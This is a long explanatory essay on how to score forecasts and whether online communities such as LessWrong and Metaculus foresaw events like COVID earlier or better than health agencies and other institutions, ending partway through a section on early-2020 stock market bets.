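# Do informal online expert communities forecast fast-moving, novel events better than institutions?

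## What is being compared and how forecasts are scored

For several decades people have used mailing lists, blogs, forums and open forecasting websites to discuss and predict events that official bodies are also responsible for judging, such as epidemics, financial collapses and changes in technology. Many members believe they see novel, fast-moving events coming sooner or more clearly than those bodies do. COVID is the best-known example. *What is LessWrong good for?*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of AI, lists COVID, cryptocurrency and the rise of large language models among the forum's successes. The post also offers a less flattering explanation, that the forum may simply have attracted clever people who already cared about those subjects.

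Famous examples are poor evidence for the belief because, after a disaster, journalists look for the people who predicted it, but hardly anyone looks for those who predicted disasters that never came. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses a simulation to show how far this can mislead. The simulation drew 10,000 values of a quantity and gave two imaginary forecasters the same information about each. One forecast the most likely value. The other, the "extremist", added 2.5 to it every time, an enormous error for a quantity with a standard deviation of 1. Overall, the unbiased forecaster missed by 0.64 on average and the extremist by 2.51. Among the largest 5 percent of values, however, the extremist did better, with an average miss of 1.16 against 1.35, so anyone who compared the two only after extreme events would have picked the worse forecaster.

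*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that a forecaster who expects scrutiny only after a crisis has an incentive to exaggerate the chance of one, because a false alarm carries no penalty and a correct warning brings interviews and book sales.

Denrell and Fang's *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) found a similar pattern among real forecasters, using the Wall Street Journal's regular survey of economists. It counted an outcome as extreme if it lay 20 percent above or below the average prediction. The economists who were best at calling extreme outcomes had worse records overall, and the analyst with the most correct extreme calls had the worst record of all (FT Alphaville, *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?*, 2011). One economist, Sohn, won attention for a bold call after ranking 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the previous two periods (Warwick Business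 School, *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*).

Some correct alarms reflect more than luck. The distortion that Lerch and colleagues describe is worst when chance outweighs the evidence, and we learn more from a correct alarm when the evidence pointed clearly one way. But we can't tell from the alarm alone which kind of case it was. A better method is to collect every forecast in which a group gave an event, say, a 70 percent chance or more, and count how many of those events happened.

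### Communities and institutions

An informal online expert community is a group of people who discuss and forecast a subject in public, on blogs, mailing lists, forums or open platforms, without an official mandate. Members count as experts because of what they know, whether they learned it at work or by obsessive reading. An institution is a body with a formal mandate or professional standing to judge the subject, such as a health agency, an intelligence service, a standards body or a panel of credentialed specialists. A domain expert has professional knowledge of the subject and may belong to either.

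Some communities exist only to forecast. Metaculus is a website where anyone can post probability forecasts, which the site combines and scores. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract's price can serve as a probability. Superforecasters are people whom organisers picked out for very high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments.

The two sides overlap considerably. Specialists post on forums, and one commenter on the LessWrong post credits them with much of what the forum got right about COVID and cryptocurrency. Agencies read informal sources and sometimes commission forecasts from them. On 31 December 2019, according to an AFP report in Dawn, the World Health Organization's monitoring service picked up a news item about pneumonia in Wuhan through ProMED, an international disease-reporting network. The Virginia Department of Health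 ran a forecasting tournament with Metaculus in 2021, and Metaculus' *Announcing Keep Virginia Safe II* (2023) describes a second one, meant to support the decisions of the state's health officials. Anyone comparing the two sides therefore has to decide which statements belong to which side before looking at the results.

### Four claims

People who say that a community beat the experts may mean any of four things.

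People who say that an online community forecast an event better than an institution may mean that it warned earlier. The measure for this is lead time, the number of days by which one source gave a specific warning before another. "This could be serious" is a much weaker warning than "expect school closures within weeks", so a researcher who compares a forum's vaguest early post with an agency's firmest late statement can greatly exaggerate the forum's lead. Much of the argument in *Did LessWrong call covid-19 early?*, a forum post that concludes it did not, is about which statements to compare. Lead time also ignores false alarms, so someone who predicts a crash every January can get a long lead time in the year one happens.

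They may mean that the community gave better probabilities, which were closer to what happened over many questions. A group can do this without ever being first, and a group that is first can still be wildly overconfident.

Or they may mean that the community was right when the institution was wrong. In that case, the forecasts to score are the community's dissenting claims, those that contradict what the relevant institutions say at the time. Suppose a community contradicts a health agency on twenty points and turns out to be right on four. It can point to four successes, but its success rate is 20 percent. Its claims may still have been useful to readers if members gave each one about a 20 percent chance and the precautions took little money or effort. If members gave each one a 90 percent chance, they badly misled their readers.

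Finally, they may mean that it gave better advice. In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) distinguished a forecast's quality, or how well it matches what happened, from its value, or how much it benefits a decision maker who uses it. A town may know the exact chance of a flood, for example, and still not know whether to build a wall. In the Institute for Progress' *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin quote the superforecaster Michael Story, who recalled that Dominic Cummings, then a senior adviser in the British government, got some of his most useful help during the pandemic from explanations of how the situation worked rather than from forecasts.

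### Scoring a probability

A forecast can be scored only at resolution, the moment when the outcome is known. The question must therefore have an outcome that everybody can recognise, as in "Will the country report more than 1,000 cases by 1 March?" rather than "Will the outbreak be bad?"

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. For a yes/no question, it is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

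| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 |

Squaring the error encourages honest forecasts. If the true chance of the event is q, a forecast of p scores on average q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by stating the probability they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper". A more obvious rule, scoring forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened, is not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of rolling a six with a fair die. Under the obvious rule, where higher is better, a forecaster who gives the true figure of about 17 percent scores 0.72 on average, and one who gives 5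 percent scores 0.80.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, defined the score for any number of categories whose forecast probabilities add up to 1. It is the sum of the squared gaps between each category's probability and its outcome, which is 1 if the category happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a football team is given a 50 percent chance of a win, 30 of a draw and 20 of a loss, and it wins, the score is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. Perfect forecasts score 0, and complete certainty in the wrong category scores 2. For a yes/no question this version counts the same gap twice, so a forecast of 0.8 on an event that happens scores 0.08 instead of 0.04. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, halves the sum and puts a minus sign in front, so that higher is better. Two published Brier scores for the same forecasts may therefore differ only because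 of the convention.

MacKay also points out that the Brier score for several categories can favour a forecast that gave the actual outcome a lower probability. A forecast of 55, 45 and 0 for the same match scores 0.405 when the team wins, worse than the earlier forecast's 0.38, although it gave the win a higher probability. The log score, which Metaculus uses, depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome, so it ranks these two forecasts the other way round. It also penalises confident forecasts that turn out wrong far more heavily. The choice of scoring rule therefore occasionally determines which forecaster comes out ahead.

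A score means little without a comparison, and the natural one is the score from always forecasting the base rate, which is how often events of that kind have happened in the past. Brier's example has ten forecasts of rain, with rain on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who could not tell one day from another would do best to say 30 percent every time, which scores 0.42 on his scale, where lower is better. The actual forecasts scored 0.19. The score to beat changes with the base rate. On the yes/no scale, always giving the base rate scores 0.25 where it rains every second day and 0.09 where it rains one day in ten. A score of 0.10 is therefore much better than the base-rate score in the wetter place but slightly worse in the drier one, which is why MacKay concludes that nobody can fairly compare scores from different sets of questions.

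Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events occur. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts and found that when the forecaster gave 80 percent or more, it rained about half the time, which is poor calibration. Good calibration alone is not enough, though. The forecaster who says 30 percent every day is perfectly calibrated in Brier's example and no help to anyone planning a picnic. The average Brier score breaks down into parts that show this:

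average score = f(1 − f) + calibration error − discrimination

Here f is how often the events happened overall. To get the other two terms, one groups the forecasts by stated probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the probability stated in each group and the frequency of events in it. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and f, and it is large when the forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. (Statisticians usually call this last term "resolution", which has nothing to do with the resolution of a question.)

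### Why one outcome cannot rank two forecasters

If the event happens, the earlier forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 and the forecast of 0.3 scores 0.49, so the first forecaster looks far better. But if the true chance was 40 percent, the formula above gives the two forecasts expected scores of 0.40 and 0.25. The second forecaster was closer to the true chance but will get the worse score four times in ten.

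Adding questions makes the better forecaster more likely to finish ahead, but only slowly. MacKay compares a forecaster who knows the true probabilities with one who is always 10 percentage points off, on questions where the true chance is about one half. The error worsens the weaker forecaster's score by an average of 0.01 per question, while luck moves that score by about 0.1 on any one question. Over 100 questions the weaker forecaster still has about a 16 percent chance of finishing ahead, close to the figure of about 15 percent that David Aldous reached in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019). Over 400 questions the chance falls to about 2 percent.

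In real contests nobody knows the true probabilities, so MacKay gives a rule for comparing two forecasters. If their probabilities typically differ by about 0.1, their average scores over 100 questions must differ by more than 0.02 before luck becomes an implausible explanation. MacKay won a departmental World Cup tournament of 64 matches by 0.002 and attributes the win to luck. Short contests can even reward bad forecasting. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) reports 10,000 simulated runs of a ten-question tournament, in which lucky unskilled players and players who deliberately exaggerated their probabilities did better than honest, highly skilled ones.

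All this assumes that the questions are independent, but questions about novel events seldom are. If a forecaster who happened to be gloomy answers fifty questions about an epidemic that turns out worse than expected, they will do well on most of them. Metaculus gives less weight in its tournaments to questions that are closely correlated with others. A community's record on a single crisis is much weaker evidence of its skill than the number of posts suggests.

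### What makes a comparison fair

A community's forecasts can be compared with an institution's only if both answered the same question. This is often difficult because institutions express likelihood in words, and a report that an invasion is "possible" can't be given a Brier score until someone converts the word into a probability. Researchers have tried having readers assign probabilities to US intelligence reports. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* notes that the readers' probabilities strongly resembled their own forecasts, so it is doubtful whether the exercise measured the reports at all. A worst-case scenario that an agency publishes for planning is also not a forecast of what it expects.

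The forecasts must also date from the same day, since events become easier to predict as they approach. *Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments* gives the example of industry sales: an estimate within 1 percent made a year before the sales figure is published is a better forecast than an equally close one made five days before. Metaculus deals with this by averaging a forecaster's score over the whole time a question is open. A forum thread that members update hourly has a large advantage over an official bulletin from last week, and that advantage may come only from the publishing schedule.

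Finally, both sides must have combined their members' views by the same method. An aggregate forecast combines many people's forecasts into one, for example by taking the median, and this step alone tends to improve the score. If three people give 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and the event happens, their scores average about 0.117, while the average of their forecasts, 0.7, scores 0.09. If the event does not happen, the averaged forecast is still better by the same margin. So a crowd's aggregate will usually beat a single official even if the crowd's members are individually no better.

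The method of combining forecasts also affects the comparison. An often-repeated claim holds that the best amateurs beat US intelligence analysts by 30 percent. Leech and Yagudin traced it to an unpublished study that found a gap of 35 percent. The study weighted the amateurs' forecasts by each person's past accuracy, whereas the analysts traded in a prediction market, where their own confidence determined the weights. When the comparison used similar methods for both groups, the amateurs' lead shrank to 10 percent and was no longer statistically significant. Leech and Yagudin add that studies in this field often fail to control for crowd size or how often each side updated its forecasts. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the amateurs' side of that contest, has since said it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst.

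## Why outsiders might warn first, and why they might be wrong

An online community could warn of an epidemic before a health agency does, even if it knows nothing the agency doesn't. Few of the good reasons to expect outsiders to warn first are also reasons to expect them to be right.

### The cost of a false alarm

Two people can hold the same probability and still sensibly disagree about whether to raise the alarm, because a mistake costs them different amounts. Let C be the cost of a false alarm and L the loss from staying silent when the event happens. If the event has probability p, warning costs (1 − p)C on average and silence costs pL. Warning is therefore the cheaper choice when

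p > C / (C + L)

Someone deciding whether to buy a month's food and cancel a trip might lose $200 by preparing for an epidemic that never comes, and $10,000 by being caught unprepared. They should act once the probability passes about 2 percent. An agency for which a false alarm does a quarter as much damage as a missed epidemic (C = 1, L = 4) should wait for 20 percent. If both believe the chance is 10 percent, the person expects to lose $1,000 by doing nothing and $180 by preparing, so they prepare and tell their friends. The agency expects to lose 0.4 by staying silent and 0.9 by warning, so it stays silent. If the epidemic comes, the person will look far-sighted, although both thought it equally likely. But nine times in ten it won't come, so a person who keeps warning at 10 percent should expect many false alarms.

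The probability threshold for acting depends as much on the action as on who takes it. An agency risks much less by suggesting that people keep some spare food at home than by closing schools, so a high threshold for closing schools does not justify saying nothing. A forum poster who alarms thousands of strangers, by contrast, does not pay for the trips they cancel, and so may warn at a lower probability than those readers would want.

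In *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued that the COVID pandemic was hard to predict. On 20 February 2020, a group of superforecasters gave only a 3 percent chance of 200,000 or more cases a month later, a total the world did reach. In his view, the outsiders who took the virus seriously early on were better at acting on a low probability, and did not necessarily think a disaster more likely than epidemiologists did. He compared them to the users of a forum on probabilistic reasoning, many of whom had paid to have their brains frozen after death in the hope of revival. They put the chance of success at 12 percent, while a control group with no interest in the procedure put it at 15 percent. By the same logic, a journalist who believed there was a 10 percent chance of a devastating pandemic should have made that the headline.

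Alexander had no record of the probabilities that the early warners held in February 2020, so this remains a plausible guess. His most telling example is the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who urged people early on to prepare for COVID and had given a very similar warning about Ebola in 2014. She had quoted a projection by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) of a million Ebola cases by the end of that year, but there were about 30,000. Alexander doesn't count this as a failed prediction, because her point was that the outbreak might become that bad and people ought to prepare. That is a fair defence of her advice, but it also means her warnings can't be evidence of forecasting skill, since no outcome could have counted against them.

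Institutions do sometimes act on a low probability, and they can be badly damaged by doing so. Early in 1976, a strain of swine flu appeared among army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) reports that blood tests suggested more than 200 soldiers had been infected. Scientists believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, and the government set out to vaccinate every American. *The Swine Flu Affair*, a study by Neustadt and Fineberg commissioned by the next administration, recounts that more than 40 million people received the vaccine, but the disease never reappeared and the health authorities lost credibility. Most of the CDC's advisers seem to have privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 percent, but they did not compare figures when they met. David Sencer, then the CDC's director,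 refused to give his superiors a number and wrote of a "strong possibility".

One adviser later explained the decision to Neustadt and Fineberg with a grid of four boxes, described in their chapter *Reflections*. Public health suffers avoidable harm only in the box with a pandemic and no vaccination programme, while a programme with no pandemic counts as a good outcome. This amounts to setting C at zero, which makes any probability above zero a good enough reason to vaccinate the whole country. Neustadt and Fineberg argue that Sencer should have thought harder about the more likely case, in which no pandemic came and the CDC's reputation suffered. Officials who remember 1976 have a good reason, which their critics on the internet lack, to want more evidence before they speak.

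### Copying other people

Experts also have careers to protect. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that managers who worry about their reputations may copy other managers' investments and ignore their own good information. The paper assumed that capable managers tend to see the same evidence while incapable ones see only noise, so a manager who agrees with colleagues looks capable. *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) sums up the incentive as "share the blame".

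Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, found that managers will copy one another even when capable people's errors are unrelated. The same reasoning applies to two flu advisers who give their opinions in turn. Everyone initially thinks an outbreak has a 60 percent chance of dying out, and each adviser has private evidence that points the right way 70 percent of the time. The first adviser's evidence is reassuring, and she says so. The second adviser's evidence is alarming and exactly cancels hers, which takes him back to 60 percent. He will look competent if his opinion matches the outcome, and the outbreak will probably still die out, so he agrees with her and keeps the alarming evidence to himself. Anyone who takes the two opinions at face value will believe that both advisers had reassuring evidence.

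The best theoretical argument for listening to outsiders is probably that an anonymous commenter has no career to lose and can post alarming evidence. But outsiders fear ridicule too. A reader commenting on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's post *On "armchair epidemiology"* (2020) recalled telling colleagues at a faculty lunch in mid-February that it would be a good idea to cancel a big physics meeting. Several people laughed, and the head of the department called it "fear-mongering". Members of an alarmed forum may similarly ridicule a fellow member who thinks the danger is exaggerated.

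People also copy one another when reputation doesn't matter to them at all. In 1992 Banerjee, and separately Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, described what economists now call an information cascade, in which people sensibly ignore their own evidence because other people's choices seem to outweigh it. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, survey the research since then. Their simplest model works like this when the choice is whether to prepare for an epidemic:

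- Each person has one piece of private evidence, which is right with probability p, and sees what earlier people did but not why.
- The first person follows her own evidence. If she prepares, everyone can tell that her evidence was alarming.
- If the second person's evidence is also alarming, he prepares too. If it is reassuring, it cancels hers and he tosses a coin.
- Suppose both prepare. The third person knows that the first had alarming evidence and that the second probably did. Together these outweigh her own evidence, so she prepares whatever it shows.
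- Her choice therefore tells the fourth person nothing new, and he is in the same position as she was. So is everyone after him.

The crowd makes the right choice with probability p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)]. When each person's evidence is right 60 percent of the time (p = 0.6), this is 63 percent, so a thousand people do only three percentage points better than one person acting alone. If they could see each other's evidence, they would almost certainly get it right. Cascades also start quickly. With very weak evidence, there is a 75 percent chance that one has begun after two people, and only about one chance in a thousand that none has begun after ten. The same evidence in a different order can produce the opposite result, because the first two people have so much influence. The theory has some empirical support. In a field experiment that Bikhchandani and colleagues cite, professionals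 at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's mistaken choices even when their own information pointed the other way.

Whether forums or institutions suffer more from cascades depends on what people can see. Forum members often post their data and calculations, while an official bulletin may give only a conclusion. This gives forums an advantage, but they lose it when readers skip the argument and look at how many people agree. Forecasting sites have a further advantage because they ask for a probability, which lets the next person see a change as small as 30 to 34 percent that a yes or no would hide. In theory, cascades don't form when choices can vary this finely.

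A slightly better-informed first speaker can make a group's judgment worse. If everyone knows that the first person's evidence is a little more reliable than their own, even the second person copies her, and the whole group ends up relying on one person's evidence. An early statement from a health agency could have this effect on doctors, and a famous blogger could have it on a forum. The Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, had its judges vote in reverse order of seniority, which kept the senior judges from swaying the rest.

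Overconfident people, by contrast, can help. If every second person in the model trusts their own evidence too much and follows it when they should have tossed a coin, their choices reveal that evidence to the people after them. At p = 0.6, this raises the crowd's chance of ending up right from 63 to 69 percent, although the overconfident people are no more accurate than anyone else when they choose. A stubborn online community might help public debate in the same way, even if most of its own conclusions are wrong.

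### When the crowd thinks alike

Large forums and forecasting sites have the advantage of averaging. Gregory Lewis, a researcher on catastrophic biological risks, gives the standard arithmetic in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017): if 100 people guess independently, the typical error of their average is ten times smaller than that of a single guess. The word "independently" matters a great deal here. If each person's error has variance s², and any two people's errors correlate at r, the average of n people's estimates has variance

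s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

If each person's error has variance s² and any two people's errors have correlation r, the average of n people's errors has variance s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, because the variance of the sum has n terms of s² and n(n − 1) terms of rs². For 100 people with independent errors, the variance is 0.01s², and the typical error is a tenth of one person's. With a correlation of 0.3, an illustrative figure, the variance is 0.307s², and the typical error is a little over half of one person's. Increasing the group to a million people would only reduce the variance to about 0.3s². Four people with independent errors would do better, at 0.25s².

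Members of a forum who read the same blogs and admire the same writers are likely to make the same mistakes, so a thread with hundreds of agreeing comments may contain the equivalent of three or four independent opinions. Committees have the same problem. In *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg complain that expert panels, such as those of influenza specialists, drift towards "group think" and overselling because their members have known each other for a long time. The formula doesn't show whether errors are more correlated within forums or within panels, but it does suggest that readers should consult both. If a forum and an expert panel each have a variance of 0.307s² and their errors are unrelated to each other, the average of the two has half that variance.

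People who defer to one another make the problem worse. Lewis gives an example with three equally able people whose own judgements of a claim are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, which average 0.53. The second person hears the first and announces 0.6, halfway between their views. An onlooker who averages the announced figure with the other two gets 0.6, because the first person's opinion is counted one and a half times. A commenter on Lewis's essay simulated a crowd guessing a cow's weight in turn, with each person mixing their own observation with the average so far. The more they deferred, the more slowly the crowd approached the right answer. Lewis suggests that people track both their own impression and their considered view after allowing for what others think, and usually publish their own impression.

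### Being right by luck

If 100 online communities with no special skill each had an independent 5 percent chance of calling a major event correctly by luck, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99 percent. On average, five would succeed.

Communities that correctly call an extreme event may still forecast worse than average overall, like the economists in Denrell and Fang's research. According to NYU Stern's summary of that research, *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, people who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme calls. According to Denrell's *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013), the most accurate economists overall were those whose predictions stayed closest to conventional wisdom.

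In a post on COVID at the end of March 2020, Aaronson named eight people, including Bill Gates and the economist Robin Hanson, whom he wished he had listened to in early February. He made the list after learning who had been right, and a commenter, David Karger, asked how many equally unorthodox people had been wrong. Aaronson replied that being unpopularly right is still significant evidence of reliability, especially if the person was right for the right reasons and on the smaller questions too. He added that, given the stakes, he was multiplying his usual adjustment to his trust in such people by about a thousand.

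Both had a point, and an invented example shows how far each one goes. Suppose five of the 100 communities are truly skilled and have a 50 percent chance of calling the event, while the other 95 have a 5 percent chance. On average, 2.5 skilled communities and 4.75 lucky ones will get it right. A correct call therefore raises the chance that a community is skilled from 5 percent to about 34 percent, a large increase, but luck is still the likelier explanation. A second correct call on an unrelated event would raise it to about 84 percent. Aaronson's multiplier doesn't belong in this calculation, because the number of deaths in a pandemic is a good reason to care who predicted it but doesn't affect how likely a lucky guess was.

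### Whether to defer to the experts

Both sides of this argument appear in a 2017 dispute between two LessWrong writers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder, argued in *Inadequate Equilibria* that whether people should think they can do something unusually well depends on how the institution works. Aaronson explains in his *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky* that a random blogger could plausibly be right against a central bank if even the bank staff who knew the blogger was right would find it hard to act on that knowledge. Yudkowsky also warned against applying this too freely, writing in *Living in an inadequate world* that sloppy thinkers will always find some reason to dismiss physicists' opinions on the Higgs boson, and will see broken institutions wherever they look.

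The book's main success story was the Bank of Japan. Yudkowsky had concluded from economics blogs that the bank was printing far too little money, at a cost of trillions of dollars. A new governor reversed the policy in 2013, and Yudkowsky reported that output, which had been falling, immediately grew by 2.3 percent. Matthew Barnett checked the official figures for *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* (2023). Output had not been falling, except in the slump after the financial crisis. It grew by about 2.0 percent in 2013, with no visible change in the trend, and inflation did not settle at the bank's 2 percent target. Barnett doesn't think the bank was wrong to print more money, so Yudkowsky's advice may still have been good. But the evidence that Yudkowsky had beaten the experts is much weaker than he claimed, and Aaronson had accepted it without question in his review.

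Lewis took the opposite position, arguing that your own conviction should count for no more than that of one other equally able and informed person, and for much less than that of real experts. Suppose Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees, have heard all of each other's reasons and still disagree. Adam is 80 percent sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice is 40 percent sure. A stranger who knew only this would say 60 percent, and over thousands of such trees would have a smaller error than someone who always sided with Adam. Adam has no more reason than the stranger to favor his own estimate. Lewis answered the objection that experts are biased by asking, "How are you better?" Ideology may distort academic economics, for example, but amateurs have ideologies too and know less economics.

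Yudkowsky objects that this kind of modesty makes people ignore what they know about how they reached their opinions. He notes that most dreamers believe they are awake, so someone who considered only that fact would have to put the probability of being asleep now at about a third. The comparison is fair but limited, because people can usually check whether they are awake, and it is much harder to check that you reason better than a central banker. Yudkowsky would need a scored record of his disagreements with experts to show that he can tell when he is right to disagree. Lewis has no such record either. His impression is that the best-known contrarians, like venture capitalists, are right more often than chance but still wrong most of the time.

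Deference to experts is least useful when events are new and fast, which is when online communities say they do best. Lewis admits that someone who waits for expert opinion to change will be late, and that it can be hard to identify the experts. He suggests that in the early 1940s most explosives specialists would probably have denied that a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones was coming, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said that it was. In the first weeks of an unfamiliar epidemic or technology, outsiders may have to make a similar choice between specialists, which takes some judgement of the subject.

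Even if Lewis is right, contrarians can be worth hearing. The person in the earlier example, who had a 2 percent threshold, should buy the food even if the community raising the alarm is usually wrong.

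## Who warned about COVID between January and March 2020

LessWrong members often cite COVID as the clearest case of their community foreseeing a disaster. The claim is fairly easy to check because most of what people wrote in early 2020 still has a date. News of pneumonia in Wuhan had reached the World Health Organization (WHO) by 31 December 2019, so none of them discovered the outbreak. For the next ten weeks, people argued about whether the virus would spread around the world and how many it would kill.

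Most of the dates in this table come from writers who later went back over those weeks. *Has LessWrong been a good early alarm bell for the pandemic?*, a forum post from April 2020, counted LessWrong's early posts. *Did LessWrong call covid-19 early?*, published in December 2025 by a writer called Yarrow, compared those posts with official statements and news reports. On the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak compared one group of experts with two of their critics.

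| Date (2020) | Side | Warning, with any figure given |
|---|---|---|
| 24 January | Online | Travis Fisher predicts a big outbreak on Metaculus |
| 25 January | Institution | Imperial College London estimates that each case infects 2.6 others and that control measures must block "well over 60% of transmission" |
| 26 January | Online | Matthew Barnett gives "a non-negligible probability (>2%)" to more than 50 million deaths within a year |
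| 30 January | Institution | The WHO declares a global health emergency |
| 2 February | Press, quoting experts | The New York Times reports that the virus is "now likely to become a pandemic that circles the globe" |
| About 10 February | Online | Wei Dai bets on a fall in share prices, and mentions it in public about two weeks later |
| 24 February | Market | The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has its first sharp fall |
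| 25 February | Institution | The CDC calls wider spread "more really a question of when"; San Francisco declares an emergency |
| 26 February | Institution | Canada's health minister advises people to stockpile food and medicine |
| 27 February | Online | Jacob Falkovich writes, "I am now giving you permission to do something about COVID-19" |
| 11 March | Institution | The WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic |

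Apart from the forecasts on Metaculus, only Barnett's warning came with a probability, so the others are hard to score. A warning's lead time also depends largely on which WHO statement it is measured against. Falkovich wrote 28 days after the WHO declared an emergency but 13 days before it called COVID a pandemic.

### Experts and amateurs in late January

Imperial estimated that each case up to 18 January caused an average of 2.6 new infections, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 3.5. An epidemic shrinks only when this number falls below 1, so control measures would have to prevent more than 1 − 1/2.6, or about 62 percent, of infections. That threshold would be a third at the low end of the range and 71 percent at the high end. Imperial did not say that a pandemic was coming, but its estimate implied one unless governments could prevent about three in five infections.

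Other specialists published similar figures within days. The University of Washington (2020) summarised work by two teams. One estimated 2.69 infections per case and about 75,800 infections in Wuhan alone by 25 January. China had confirmed 2,808 cases by the next day. The other team forecast more than 190,000 cases in Wuhan by 4 February.

Matthew Barnett, an amateur who had spent several hours reading about the virus, posted a warning on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money. Many of its users also read LessWrong. Barnett argued that the virus had the features scientists expected of a disastrous pandemic: it seemed to spread before symptoms appeared, few people were immune and no treatment existed. He quoted Imperial's estimate as evidence, so his warning depended partly on an institution's work.

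The weakest part of his argument was a curve he fitted to China's confirmed cases, which were growing by about 48 percent a day. That growth couldn't have lasted, because at that rate everyone on Earth would have had the virus by early March. Some of it probably came from testing catching up with earlier infections.

The event that Barnett described did not happen, since the pandemic killed about 5 million people in 2020. That outcome is consistent with a forecast of a little over 2 percent, but it isn't strong evidence of skill. Based on the forecast, he advised people to learn how to avoid infection and to warn older people, who were most at risk. These steps took little effort, so they made sense even at a small probability.

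Barnett later said he had almost kept quiet. He was usually sceptical of predictions of doom, and hardly anyone on the forums he respected, apart from Fisher, was predicting anything big. Two friends persuaded him, with an argument he associated with *Inadequate Equilibria*, that other people's silence had little to do with the evidence. The argument helped him here, but it would have encouraged him just as much if he had been wrong.

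Barnett's post came one day after Imperial's estimate, a week before the New York Times article and 30 days before the CDC's warning. The 30-day gap overstates his lead, because the CDC was describing something it thought almost certain, while he was describing something he thought unlikely.

### What the forecasters expected

Readers of Barnett's post disagreed about the danger. One pointed out that Thailand had diagnosed its first cases more than two weeks earlier and still had only 14, all brought from China. This was a sensible reason to doubt that the virus would spread easily abroad.

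Another reader, William Kiely, offered to bet up to $100 at even odds that the confirmed death toll would not pass 10,000 by the end of 2020. A friend took the bet on 30 January, but nobody else did. A few days later Kiely changed his mind and gave about a 60 percent chance that deaths would pass 10,000, partly because the median forecast on Metaculus had risen from about 3,500 to slightly over 10,000.

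The Metaculus user Jgalt (2020) had opened that question, *How many people will die as a result of the 2019 novel coronavirus*, on 27 January. Metaculus resolved it in 2022 at 5.08 million deaths, so the median in early February was too low by a factor of about 500. The community's forecast had reached 2.04 million when the question closed in November 2020. The remaining gap probably reflects deaths that countries never recorded as COVID.

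An earlier question, Metaculus' *How many human infections of the 2019 novel coronavirus* (2020), opened on 19 January with a scale that stopped at 100,000 infections. When it closed on 10 February, forecasters still gave about a 21 percent chance that fewer than 100,000 people would catch the virus in 2020. Epidemiologists had already estimated about 75,000 infections for a single city in January. The real number had passed 100,000 by early March.

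Some amateurs instead overestimated the danger. Justin Shovelain, commenting on Barnett's post, multiplied a one-third chance of a worldwide pandemic by a one-half chance that any given person would catch the virus and a 9 percent chance that an infected person would die. This gave each person about a 1 in 67 chance of dying, or 116 million expected deaths. Another commenter, Sean, who had been asking people on social media to tone down alarming claims, bet £500 against Shovelain's £50 that fewer than a tenth of that number, 11.6 million, would die within a year. The toll stayed well below that limit.

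Shovelain's decision to accept may have been reasonable, because at those odds he needed only about a 9 percent chance of winning to come out ahead on average. By late February, the Metaculus forecast put the chance of more than 11.6 million deaths at 16 percent. Sean wrote that he would not have offered the same odds on 27 February.

The comments under one early and much-praised warning included a prediction that was hundreds of times too low and another that was about twenty times too high. Someone looking back later for a correct forecast would have had a wide range of predictions to choose from.

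### The stock market

Share prices are a useful comparison because traders lose money when they are wrong. Prices also fell late. The Dow Jones index of American companies reached a record on 12 February, and the S&P 500 fell about 7.5 percent between 14 and 25 February.

Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong member, made the best-known bet against the market. Dai bought put options, which give their owner the right to sell at a fixed price until a certain date and so gain value when prices fall. They would pay out if the S&P 500 was below 3,000 on 17 April, which required a fall of about a tenth. In the *Open & Welcome Thread* (2020), a LessWrong page for short comments, Dai reported that the options had at one point lost 40 percent because the market kept rising. They were later up 125 percent, and soon afterwards 700 percent.

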